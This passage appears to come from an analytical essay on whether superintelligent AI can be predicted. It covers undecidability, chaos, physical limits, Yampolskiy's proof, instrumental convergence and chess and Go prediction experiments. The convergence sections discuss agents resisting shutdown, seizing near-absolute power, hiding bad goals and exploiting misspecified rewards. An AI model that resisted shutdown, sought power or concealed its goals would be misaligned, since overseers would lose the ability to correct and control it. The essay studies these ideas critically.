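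The example of television also has a limit, because you can't predict that someone will solve a problem unless you can state the problem. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who held that each scientific answer raises new questions, so people today lack the concepts to ask some of the questions that future scientists will study. Nobody in 1800 could have predicted that biologists would find the gene for a disease, because the concept of a gene didn't exist yet.

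Popper claimed less than step 3 suggests. He accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and said that he had ruled out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge influences the events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also distrusted unconditional forecasts about society because human history is neither isolated nor repetitive. He thought that astronomers can predict eclipses only because the solar system is both.

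These limits apply even without superhuman machines. Yampolskiy quotes the remark that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, even though the people in both were *Homo sapiens*. People in the tenth century lacked knowledge, not intelligence. A superintelligence would also face this limit, because Popper also offered a formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

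But superhuman machines could make the limit matter sooner. Suppose a forecast about medicine usually holds until ten years' worth of new discoveries make it obsolete. If machines made a century's worth of discoveries every year, the same forecast would last about five weeks. This supports the weak unpredictability claim, provided discoveries do speed up. It doesn't support a threshold, because doubling the pace would halve the forecast's life whether people or machines made the discoveries.

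### Programs that no general test can settle

Computer science has stricter results. The halting problem is to find a procedure that always determines correctly, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists. In modern terms, the proof starts by assuming that a program H can do this. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's output is "yes" and stopping if it is "no". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption and shows that H cannot exist.

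Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends this to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose you had a test that could tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "launch". To find out whether a program stops, you could write a second program that runs the first without printing anything and then prints "launch". The second program prints the word only if the first stops, so your test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

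Rice's theorem applies to a single procedure that has to be right about all programs, and it doesn't imply that any particular program is unpredictable. If a program prints "hello" and stops, anyone who can read it knows what it will do. Engineers can also prove that a particular sorting program always sorts correctly. They can use checking tools that sometimes answer "don't know", which the theorem allows because these tools don't claim to settle every case. A builder who wants predictable software can therefore reject any program that the tool can't settle.

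Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian, who say Turing's work shows that nobody can ensure an algorithm has certain properties without running it. This is too strong, since the proof about the sorting program doesn't require running the program. Running a program may not settle the matter either, because a program that hasn't stopped after a billion steps may still stop later.

The limit also doesn't depend on how intelligent a program is. A few lines of code can check the even numbers from 4 upwards, one after another, and stop on finding one that is not the sum of two primes. In 1742 the mathematician Christian Goldbach conjectured that there is no such number. Each step is simple arithmetic, but for more than 250 years nobody could prove whether the program would stop. Undecidability does have a threshold, since it requires a system that can run any program, but ordinary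 computers passed it in the 1940s. If a superintelligence is a computer program, it can't decide the halting problem for all programs either.

Turing's and Rice's results are also about what a program will do if it has no time limit. Anyone can find out whether a program prints "launch" within its first billion steps by running it for that many steps. Most useful forecasts have a deadline, so they are usually difficult because the answer takes too long to compute, not because no procedure could give it.

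### Processes without a shortcut

Some processes have a shortcut that gives the result without working through every step. If every cell in a long row copies the colour of its left neighbour at each step, the pattern will have moved a million cells to the right after a million steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many other processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to run the process or do an equal amount of calculation. He called this computational irreducibility.

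His best-known examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour together according to a fixed rule. In one of them, rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells stay the same. With a suitable starting row, this rule can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A question about the row's distant future can therefore be as hard as the halting problem, even though the rule is simple and involves no intelligence.

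An observer may not need to know the colour of every cell, however. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, looked at the row only at intervals, and searched for a simpler rule that would predict the blocks. This method, which they call coarse-graining, worked for automata in every class of Wolfram's classification. *Prediction* (2010) reports that even rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable at a suitable scale. It compares this to the air in an office, where nobody can predict the path of a single molecule beyond a few collisions, but the temperature and pressure are easy to predict.

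In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a system with undecidable details can have a decidable coarse description. Their successes show only that some irreducible systems have useful coarse descriptions. Each description also discards information, which may be the information people care about. For example, a model could correctly predict next century's total energy use without indicating whether any humans would still be alive.

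The result of an irreducible process can still be known in advance, because a faster computer can run the process ahead of a slower one. A superintelligence could therefore know the result before people did. People would have more trouble running a superintelligence ahead of time, although its developers might test a copy and see what it did. The test would be informative only if the copy met much the same situations as the original. Relative speed matters in all of these cases, and speed can increase by any amount, large or small.

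### Errors that grow

In the early nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every law of physics and the position and velocity of every particle, and so could calculate the entire future. This would be the extreme case of a superintelligence. The biologist John Maynard Smith discussed it in *The Open Universe*, his London Review of Books review of the book in which Karl Popper attacked Laplace's idea. Popper argued that nobody can know the present with absolute precision, and that a vanishingly small difference at the start can lead to an indefinitely large one later. Maxwell had made a similar point about rocks on mountainsides. Maynard Smith added that mathematicians now study this effect under the name of chaos.

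In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially on average. Let δ be the error in measuring the system now, and let λ be the rate at which errors grow. After a time t the error is roughly δe^(λt). If Δ is the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast becomes useless when δe^(λt) = Δ. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of δ, better measurement extends it surprisingly little. If a new instrument divides δ by 1,000, the horizon grows by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, however good the old instrument was. If λ is 1 per day and a forecast is useful while it is within one degree, a thermometer accurate to a thousandth of a degree gives a horizon of 6.9 days. A thermometer a thousand times more accurate extends it to 13.8 days, and one a million times more accurate to 20.7 days. A forecast one year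 ahead would require an initial error with 158 zeros after the decimal point.

This limit also applies to a superintelligence. It could build better instruments and correct errors in the model, but λ depends on the system, not the observer. λ varies enormously between chaotic systems. For the inner planets, the astronomer Jacques Laskar estimated in 1989 that 1/λ is about five million years, so measuring their positions a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction horizon by about 35 million years. An astronomer with a modest telescope can therefore predict the position of Mars much further ahead than a superintelligence could predict a thunderstorm.

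The horizon also applies only to the details that chaos affects. Someone in Norway can't say whether it will rain on a given day next January but can be confident that the month will be colder than July. A capable agent can also make things more predictable by controlling them. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, and anyone who knows the setting can predict the indoor temperature months ahead. A superintelligence could do the same on a larger scale, but this would help people predict the future only if they knew the superintelligence's goals.

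Superhuman minds might also shorten the horizon T. If they made every process in an economy run ten times faster and changed nothing else, λ would be ten times larger and T would fall to a tenth of its previous value. Nobody has measured λ for human society, so this example only illustrates the formula. But under the formula, T does not suddenly drop to zero at any level of intelligence.

### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

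Only Yampolskiy's result in *Unpredictability of AI* is specifically about minds smarter than ours. He presents it as an impossibility result, and his proof generalizes the chess argument. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make them, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which by definition no person is. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem and Wolfram's irreducibility as related work but doesn't use them in the proof.

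If "accurately" means without any mistakes, the proof rules out only perfect prediction. It is consistent with a predictor that makes one mistake in a million predictions. The proof doesn't give a minimum error rate or show that the errors would affect the decisions that matter most.

The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a mind's decisions must be as smart as that mind. But a patient person with pencil and paper can predict every digit that a pocket calculator will display, even though the calculator is better at multiplication in the sense that it is much faster. If a superintelligence were smarter than people only because it was faster, a person with enough time might likewise predict everything it decided, although probably too late to be of use. Other methods require no cleverness from the predictor, such as running an exact copy of the system on the same input or reading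 a plan that the system published before acting on it.

To exclude these cases, Yampolskiy would have to say how much time the predictor has, which tools she may use and what she can see of the system. If she must work alone, answer before the system does and see nothing of its reasoning, his conclusion is very plausible. It is also nearly true by definition, because it then amounts to little more than the claim that a person can't do unaided what only a superintelligence can do.

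The proof's reasoning applies to any two minds of unequal ability, including a club chess player and a grandmaster. It therefore sets no special threshold at the point where a machine surpasses the smartest person, even though its premise becomes true there. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. He offers no measurements to support this, but if it is right, unpredictability increases steadily with the gap, without a jump. He also quotes the observation that a program less competent than a person may still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

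*FlyAI* (2024), which adopts Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability, proposes feeding a living fly's responses into an AI system's decisions, on the view that a less predictable system is safer. An outsider would struggle to predict such a system's next choice, but that wouldn't make the system smarter than the outsider. So failing to predict a system's exact actions is poor evidence that it is more intelligent than people.

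Yampolskiy's proof, like his definition of unpredictability, concerns exact actions, not outcomes. It is therefore compatible with Vingean uncertainty and doesn't support the strong unpredictability claim. He repeated the definition and the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

*Unpredictability of AI* concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe, though people can still make it safer. The proof doesn't establish that complete safety is impossible, because engineers can sometimes guarantee that every possible action is acceptable without knowing which one will occur. For example, nobody can predict which floor a lift will be called to next, but a mechanical lock can keep its doors shut between floors. A similar guarantee would be much harder to find for a superintelligence acting freely in the world, because it has far more options than a lift, including some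 nobody has thought of. To prove that no such guarantee is possible, Yampolskiy would need a further argument about the actions open to the system.

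## What theory lets us foresee about superintelligence

These results don't rule out forecasting outcomes, limits or pace, but such forecasts need a premise that holds however clever a superintelligence becomes. Some of these premises come from physics and mathematics. Others come from knowing what a machine is trying to achieve, or that many machines will have to compete.

### Limits on every machine

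No signal travels faster than light, which limits how widely a fast mind can spread. Suppose a machine thinks a million times faster than a person. A message to a computer 10,000 kilometres away takes at least a thirtieth of a second, which is as long for that machine as nine hours are for us. The reply takes as long again. Such a mind must either stay compact or consist of parts that act for long periods without communicating.

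Computing also takes energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree. At 20 °C, T is 293 and the minimum is about 2.8 × 10^−21 joules, so a machine running on one watt can erase at most 3.6 × 10^20 bits a second. A colder machine could erase more, and one that never erased anything could in principle avoid releasing this heat.

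The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 how fast any computer could run. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to change from one distinct state to another at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. By Einstein's E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. To reach that limit, the computer would have to convert all its mass into radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees.

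One objection is that these limits are too remote to exclude much. A supercomputer performs about 10^18 operations a second, so Lloyd's single kilogram would be more than 10^32 times faster. Nobody can name a feat that is possible at 10^40 operations a second but not at 10^30, so we learn almost nothing from knowing that 10^51 is out of reach. Landauer's limit is closer but still leaves a lot of room. Supercomputers of the mid-2020s use around 10^−11 joules for one arithmetical operation, over three billion times the minimum for erasing a bit, although part of that gap exists because each operation handles many bits. Machines could design more efficient chips and programs before building more power stations. This weakens the argument, made by some people, that Landauer's limit would slow an intelligence explosion by forcing machines to build power stations before they could think much more.

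A limit may rule out only one way of doing something. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, checking one position per operation, would need about 4 × 10^119 seconds to check them all, and only about 4 × 10^17 seconds have passed since the Big Bang. So nobody will ever play Go by examining every position. Yet in 2016 AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players after examining a tiny fraction of them.

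Some physical limits are much nearer. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If people or machines on the ground doubled their use of energy from fuels and reactors thirteen times, their waste heat would exceed the absorbed sunlight and the planet would warm by more than 50 degrees. No intelligence could change this, so an economy that kept growing would have to use energy more efficiently, rely on sunlight or move into space, or else it would make the Earth uninhabitable. Which of these would happen depends on what those in charge want, so we can't predict it from physics alone.

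Nielsen argued in 1998 that we can learn what future technologies can't do without knowing what they will be. One of his examples was the 1982 discovery, by two groups of physicists, that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. Both groups used only facts known since the 1920s, so existing theories may imply other limits that nobody has noticed.

Nielsen's example from computer science was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of a network of simple logical operations from a compressed description of the network. A description n bits long can stand for about 2^n operations, which for n = 300 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary algorithm can solve every case efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Nielsen overstated the result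 when he wrote that this was proven for quantum computers too. Most specialists believe it, but nobody has proved it even for non-quantum computers that make random choices. As with the halting problem, a superintelligence might also be able to solve all the cases it needed. Nielsen conceded that such constraints are "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future institutions.

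At least one mathematical limit can guide a decision, however. To use a one-time pad, a sender scrambles a message with a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. An eavesdropper who intercepts the scrambled form of ATTACK learns only that the message has six letters, because a different and equally likely key would turn the same scrambled letters into DEFEND. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that this method is perfectly secure, whatever computing power the eavesdropper has. A sender today can therefore write a message that no superintelligence will ever decipher without the key. This prediction is dependable and useful, so the strong unpredictability claim is false as stated. But the prediction is very narrow, because a superintelligence might still steal the key or trick the recipient into revealing the message.

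### Predicting a mind from its goals

Bostrom tried to predict far more in his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what those minds value. The minds would then have the technology to make the world fit their values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value has an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what that value favours. Bostrom expected history to follow one of a fairly small number of tracks, each leading to an attractor, and called this the track hypothesis.

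If the hypothesis is right, the distant future may be easier to predict than the near future, because many sequences of events would lead to the same outcome. But it requires the builders to make no serious mistake, the machine to keep its basic values forever, and one set of values to prevail without compromise. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, but he set this case aside because he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He also admitted that even if we knew which value would prevail, we might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would maximise it.

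In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom took accidental goals much more seriously. He described three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do:

- **Design:** if its builders can give it a particular goal, it will pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance:** if they make it by copying a human brain, it may keep that person's motives.
- **Convergent instrumental reasons:** even if nobody knows its final goal, it may pursue means that are useful for almost any goal.

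Predicting a machine's behaviour from its design fails if its builders have given it a different goal from the one they intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes several such cases. In one, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

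Thorstad expects large errors of this kind to become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, because they will understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do while carrying out a long task of its own, since a system can know what people want and still pursue something else. As Thorstad notes, a system with bad goals might also have a reason to hide them, so forecasters can't rely on what it says about its goals.

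Inheritance avoids the problem of specifying a goal, because a copied brain comes with its motives. But copying or later enhancement could damage those motives. Even a faithful copy would face situations that its original never did. No one has held absolute power for a thousand years, so we don't know whether a person who is kind to their neighbours would stay kind in that position.

### Means that many goals share

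Convergent reasons are the most promising basis for prediction, because they require no knowledge of a system's final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any advanced system with goals would tend to improve itself, protect itself, keep its goals from changing and acquire resources, unless its designers prevented this. For example, even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while it was off. Bostrom called the general claim instrumental convergence and gave a similar list of intermediate goals.

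Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and each state s gives it a reward R(s). A reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t times its face value, where the discount rate γ is less than 1. Let V(s) be the most reward, discounted in this way, that the agent can collect starting from s. Turner and colleagues define the power of the state as

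Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the rewards that an observer thinks possible. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s already, and the first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so the formula gives it a power of 1/2, the average reward of that state. An agent that can move freely between two states, or stay in either, can settle in the better one. Its power is 2/3, the average value of the larger reward. With 99 such states, its power would be 0.99.

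The theorems don't depend on these particular probabilities. As Thorstad explains, they concern every way of shuffling a set of rewards among the states. Suppose one state offers all the options of another under different labels, and perhaps more. Then the first state has more power than the second in at least as many shuffles as it has less. Under a further condition, moving towards the larger set of options is also the best action in at least as many shuffles as moving towards the smaller set. Since shutdown leaves a single option, Turner and colleagues concluded that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from switching them off, if they could. They conjectured that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

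### Objections to convergence

A means can be useful to an agent that never pursues it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) to show that Bostrom too quickly infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. Thorstad adds that even if agents will seek some power, predicting catastrophe requires showing how much they will seek and what they will sacrifice for it. Most people pursue some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity.

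Thorstad also objects to the counting behind Turner's theorems. The shutdown state could be replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 200 states and the rest of the world has two, the best state will be in Dreamland in about 99% of shuffles. The same reasoning then implies that most agents would choose to go there, and that engineers could make them safe by offering it. A defender could answer that a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike. But this means abandoning the assumption that every shuffle counts equally, and without that assumption the number of states no longer shows that the agent would avoid shutdown.

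His other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad puts the value of helping an old lady across the street at 1 and of robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't show Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of bad shuffles without making him any more dangerous. This is a strong objection to using the theorems to predict a trained system, because training doesn't assign values at random. However, it reassures us only to the extent that we know the training worked. Someone who knows nothing about a system's values can reasonably treat all shuffles as equally likely.

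Gallow accepts this ignorance and imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with desires picked at random from all possible desires. If Sia has to make a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring her much more power. In other situations, Gallow found that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires in many simple decisions, and to keep more choices open for later.

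Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first day's prize has an even chance of being better than any particular later prize, but only one chance in ten of being the best of all, so she will probably wait. This bias towards keeping her choices open isn't the same as a desire to survive. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. With random desires she may well be more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, and judged the convergence thesis "mostly false".

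*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), challenges even the prediction that agents will preserve their goals. An agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. But an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This shows that changing one's goals need not be irrational in itself, but it is less convincing about an agent that sees the change coming. If a machine wants to cure a disease tomorrow and knows that someone will erase that aim tonight, preventing the erasure is a means to a goal it has now. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping present desires because his agent chooses by them.

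Sharadin asks a more basic question in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*: what is it to promote a goal? Arguments like Bostrom's depend on the answer because they rest on the claim that some means promote many goals. Sharadin examines two kinds of account, one of them based on probability, and argues that neither supports dangerous convergence. Gallow avoids the question by comparing the expected value of each act for the agent, but this approach requires assuming that the agent maximises expected value.

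### When power-seeking is predictable

Christian Tarsney defends a limited form of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), which replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. The larger this set, the more power the agent has. If one situation offers every lottery that a second does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first also improves on the second in every direction, as a situation with extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

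Real choices are rarely so simple, because most acts make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. Tarsney proved that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally does better in the first situation, where it is sure to get an outcome it likes. In the second, its chance of that is 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 instead of 1/9. To predict which situation an agent will choose, we need to know something about its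 goals.

The thesis predicts more when an agent could gain almost complete control. Whatever an agent's goals, being able to bring about any outcome at will is at least as good for achieving them as any other situation. Tarsney therefore expects most agents of the kind he models to be tempted by near-absolute power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. He thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world of many powerful parties where even the strongest can't hope to dominate.

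The strong unpredictability claim would lead us to expect the opposite. A machine that could overpower everyone would be more predictable in this one respect than a machine that had to bargain. The prediction is also useful, because it gives people a reason not to put near-absolute power within reach of a system whose goals they haven't verified. But it describes only a tendency, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. It also leaves open what a machine would do after seizing control of the Earth, which could be to turn it into a nature reserve or a factory.

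### A world of copied minds

When many machines compete, the goals most of them have may matter less than which of them multiply. Suppose that one agent in a hundred copies itself, so that its numbers double every year, while the other 99 never do. After seven years there will be 128 of the first kind, outnumbering the other 99. So unless somebody can prevent the copying, a society of machines could come to consist mostly of agents that acquire resources and reproduce, even if Gallow is right that random goals rarely favour this.

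Hanson made the most detailed attempt at such a forecast in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Hanson assumed that ems would become cheap before anyone built other machines of human ability, that nobody would understand brains well enough to redesign them much, and that competition would be strong and regulation weak. He then applied standard results from economics, engineering, psychology and other fields to one topic after another, to work out what was likely to happen rather than what would be desirable.

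Hanson predicted that wages would fall almost to the cost of keeping an em running. Suppose this cost is a dollar an hour and an em's work earns twenty. Employers would profit from making more copies, and the added workers would push the wage down to nearly a dollar. Human wages don't fall this way, because it takes about twenty years to raise and train another worker. Hanson also predicted that most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand people. Copying a brilliant lawyer costs no more than copying a mediocre one, so employers would make many copies of the best person for each kind of work.

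Ems may not come first, since the most capable AI systems of the 2020s came from training artificial neural networks on data, not from scanning brains. The argument about wages could also apply to other kinds of AI, because it depends only on workers being cheap to copy. But the prediction that a few hundred people would supply most of the workforce makes sense only if the workers are copies of people. Both predictions also depend on copying being unrestricted. If a government issued a fixed number of licences for ems, wages could stay far above the cost of running them.

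A forecast this detailed also needs many assumptions to be true. If it depends on ten independent assumptions, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. Hanson could reply, with good reason, that working through a consistent but improbable scenario is still useful, because a reader can change one assumption and see which conclusions still hold.

Ems also may not be superintelligent in Vinge's sense, since Hanson expected typical ems to run about a thousand times faster than people, and Vinge had argued that speed alone is not enough. Hanson could write about the friendships, work habits and cities of ems because he kept their minds human and could use what social scientists know about people. Even this knowledge might become unreliable, since employers would favour ems that tolerated endless work and the deletion of their copies. He thought the age of em might last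 only a year or two by ordinary clocks, and he made little attempt to describe the stranger era that might follow.

### What these forecasts leave open

Each kind of prediction depends on an assumption that might be false. Predictions from physical limits assume that our best theories hold under conditions far beyond those anyone has tested. Predictions from design assume that the builders specified the goal correctly and that the machine keeps it, and predictions from inheritance assume a faithful copy of a mind whose motives we understand. Predictions from convergence apply to agents that consistently choose what best serves their goals, and they are informative mainly when power is easy to gain or nearly complete. Hanson's economic predictions assume cheap copying and open competition.

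Suppose all of these assumptions hold, and a parent wants to know what life will be like for a child born shortly before the first superintelligence. Physics implies that the child will never receive a message faster than light. Convergence suggests that a machine with unknown goals would be dangerous if it could take control. Hanson's reasoning suggests that the child shouldn't count on living from wages. The parent could act on the last two points by supporting controls on such machines or saving more. But the parent can't tell from any of this whether the child will marry, vote, own a home or believe in God, or whether courts and schools will still exist. Those things depend on the values of whoever holds power and on many decisions that nobody has made yet.

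## Experiments on predicting and understanding stronger systems

Nobody can yet check a forecast about a world run by superintelligent machines. But for decades people have played games against programs that outplay them, and AI companies keep building more capable language models. Researchers can use both to measure what a weaker mind can predict about a stronger one and what the weaker mind can learn from it.

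### Predicting who wins

Chess organisations rate players on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is D points higher than her opponent's, her expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score | Forecaster's average squared error, if there are no draws |
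|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The error falls from 0.25, which is no better than an uninformed forecast, to almost zero. The forecast becomes more reliable as the gap in ability grows, as Vingean uncertainty implies. Even someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can make it by looking up the two players' ratings and doing the calculation.

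According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, while DeepMind reported 5,185 for its program AlphaGo Zero. At a gap of 1,285 points, the formula predicts that the best human would score less than one point in 1,600 games. Matches against people couldn't measure this, because the people would lose every game. The program's rating comes from games between programs, so the forecast for humans is an extrapolation, though one with little risk of being wrong.

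A rating also has to be up to date. Before AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, Lee predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1. Lee knew the rules and the program's goal, but he misjudged its strength. The public had seen only the games AlphaGo had played five months earlier against a much weaker professional, and the program had improved since then.

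Elo's formula also assumes that a single number can represent a player's strength. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could beat it. No set of ratings can represent these results, because KataGo beats those amateurs. People then learned the same trick, and in 2023 an amateur used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program. Predicting that the stronger player will win therefore works well against ordinary opponents, but it can fail badly once somebody finds a weakness that the ratings don't reflect.

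### Predicting the moves

Exact moves are much harder to predict than results. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested how often chess programs chose the move that a person had played in games from the website Lichess. The test used about 500,000 positions from each of nine player rating bands, from 1100 to 1900. It left out each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with little time on the clock. Versions of Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, chose the human's move in 33% to 41% of positions. The best version of Leela, a program that had learned by playing against itself, reached 46%.

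The researchers wanted to predict people's moves, but their results also show how well people could predict a program's moves. If Stockfish and a club player choose the same move in 40% of positions, a player who predicts that Stockfish will do whatever she would do is right 40% of the time. The deepest-searching version of Stockfish agreed with players rated 1900 only 5 percentage points more often than with players rated 1100. A player rated 1900 would almost certainly beat one rated 1100, but would be only slightly better at predicting Stockfish's moves this way.

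Agreement also didn't fall steadily as Stockfish became stronger. The three strongest versions plotted differed considerably in playing strength but matched people about equally often, and the strongest matched them best. This is some evidence against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. It isn't decisive, because the test counted correct guesses and ignored how surprising the wrong ones were. All the positions also came from games between people. Positions from games between two programs might be so unfamiliar that players would guess much worse.

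McIlroy-Young and colleagues then trained a neural network called Maia on human games. It predicted people's moves more accurately than Stockfish or Leela, even though it didn't look ahead. So a predictor with enough records of how players behave can skip some of the thinking that the players do. This counts against the premise that prediction requires equal ability, but the method would help little with the first superintelligence, because there would be no records of earlier ones to train on.

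Later predictors have improved only modestly. *Maia-2* (2024) introduced a single network for all skill levels, which predicted 53.25% of moves. *Otter* (2026) reports that a network that also uses the clock and the earlier moves of the game reaches 55.23%, while a version that uses only the position reaches 47.61%. The comparison with Maia-2 is rough because it relies on that network's published figure. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) ranks as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. *Matilda* also reports that further training on one person's games adds 4 or 5 percentage points, but that early versions needed at least 5,000 games per player.

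A program trained on well over a hundred million games still mispredicts nearly half of ordinary players' moves. This is partly because people of equal strength play different moves in the same position, so no single prediction can match them all. Exact actions are hard to predict even when the player is much weaker than the best programs, so unpredictable moves are not unique to greater minds.

### Move 37

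The most famous surprise in computer Go was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee. The move astonished the commentators and seemed to violate long-standing traditions of Go, but AlphaGo went on to win the game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move. Someone who predicted AlphaGo's moves with an accurate model of human play would therefore have had a surprise of log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits.

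In the fourth game, the stronger player failed to predict the weaker one. AlphaGo had also given Lee's 78th move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. It played badly after that move, and Lee won.

Surprise can also lead people to misjudge what they are facing. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, was so astonished by Deep Blue's play in the second game of their 1997 match that he accused IBM's team of cheating. He could see that the moves were good but couldn't believe a machine had found them by itself. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that he maintained the charge for nearly 20 years.

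### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A person who can't predict a move may still be able to understand it later. Hanson's view that any new concepts of mind could be "explained to us" (*Comments on Vinge's Singularity*) depends on this. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

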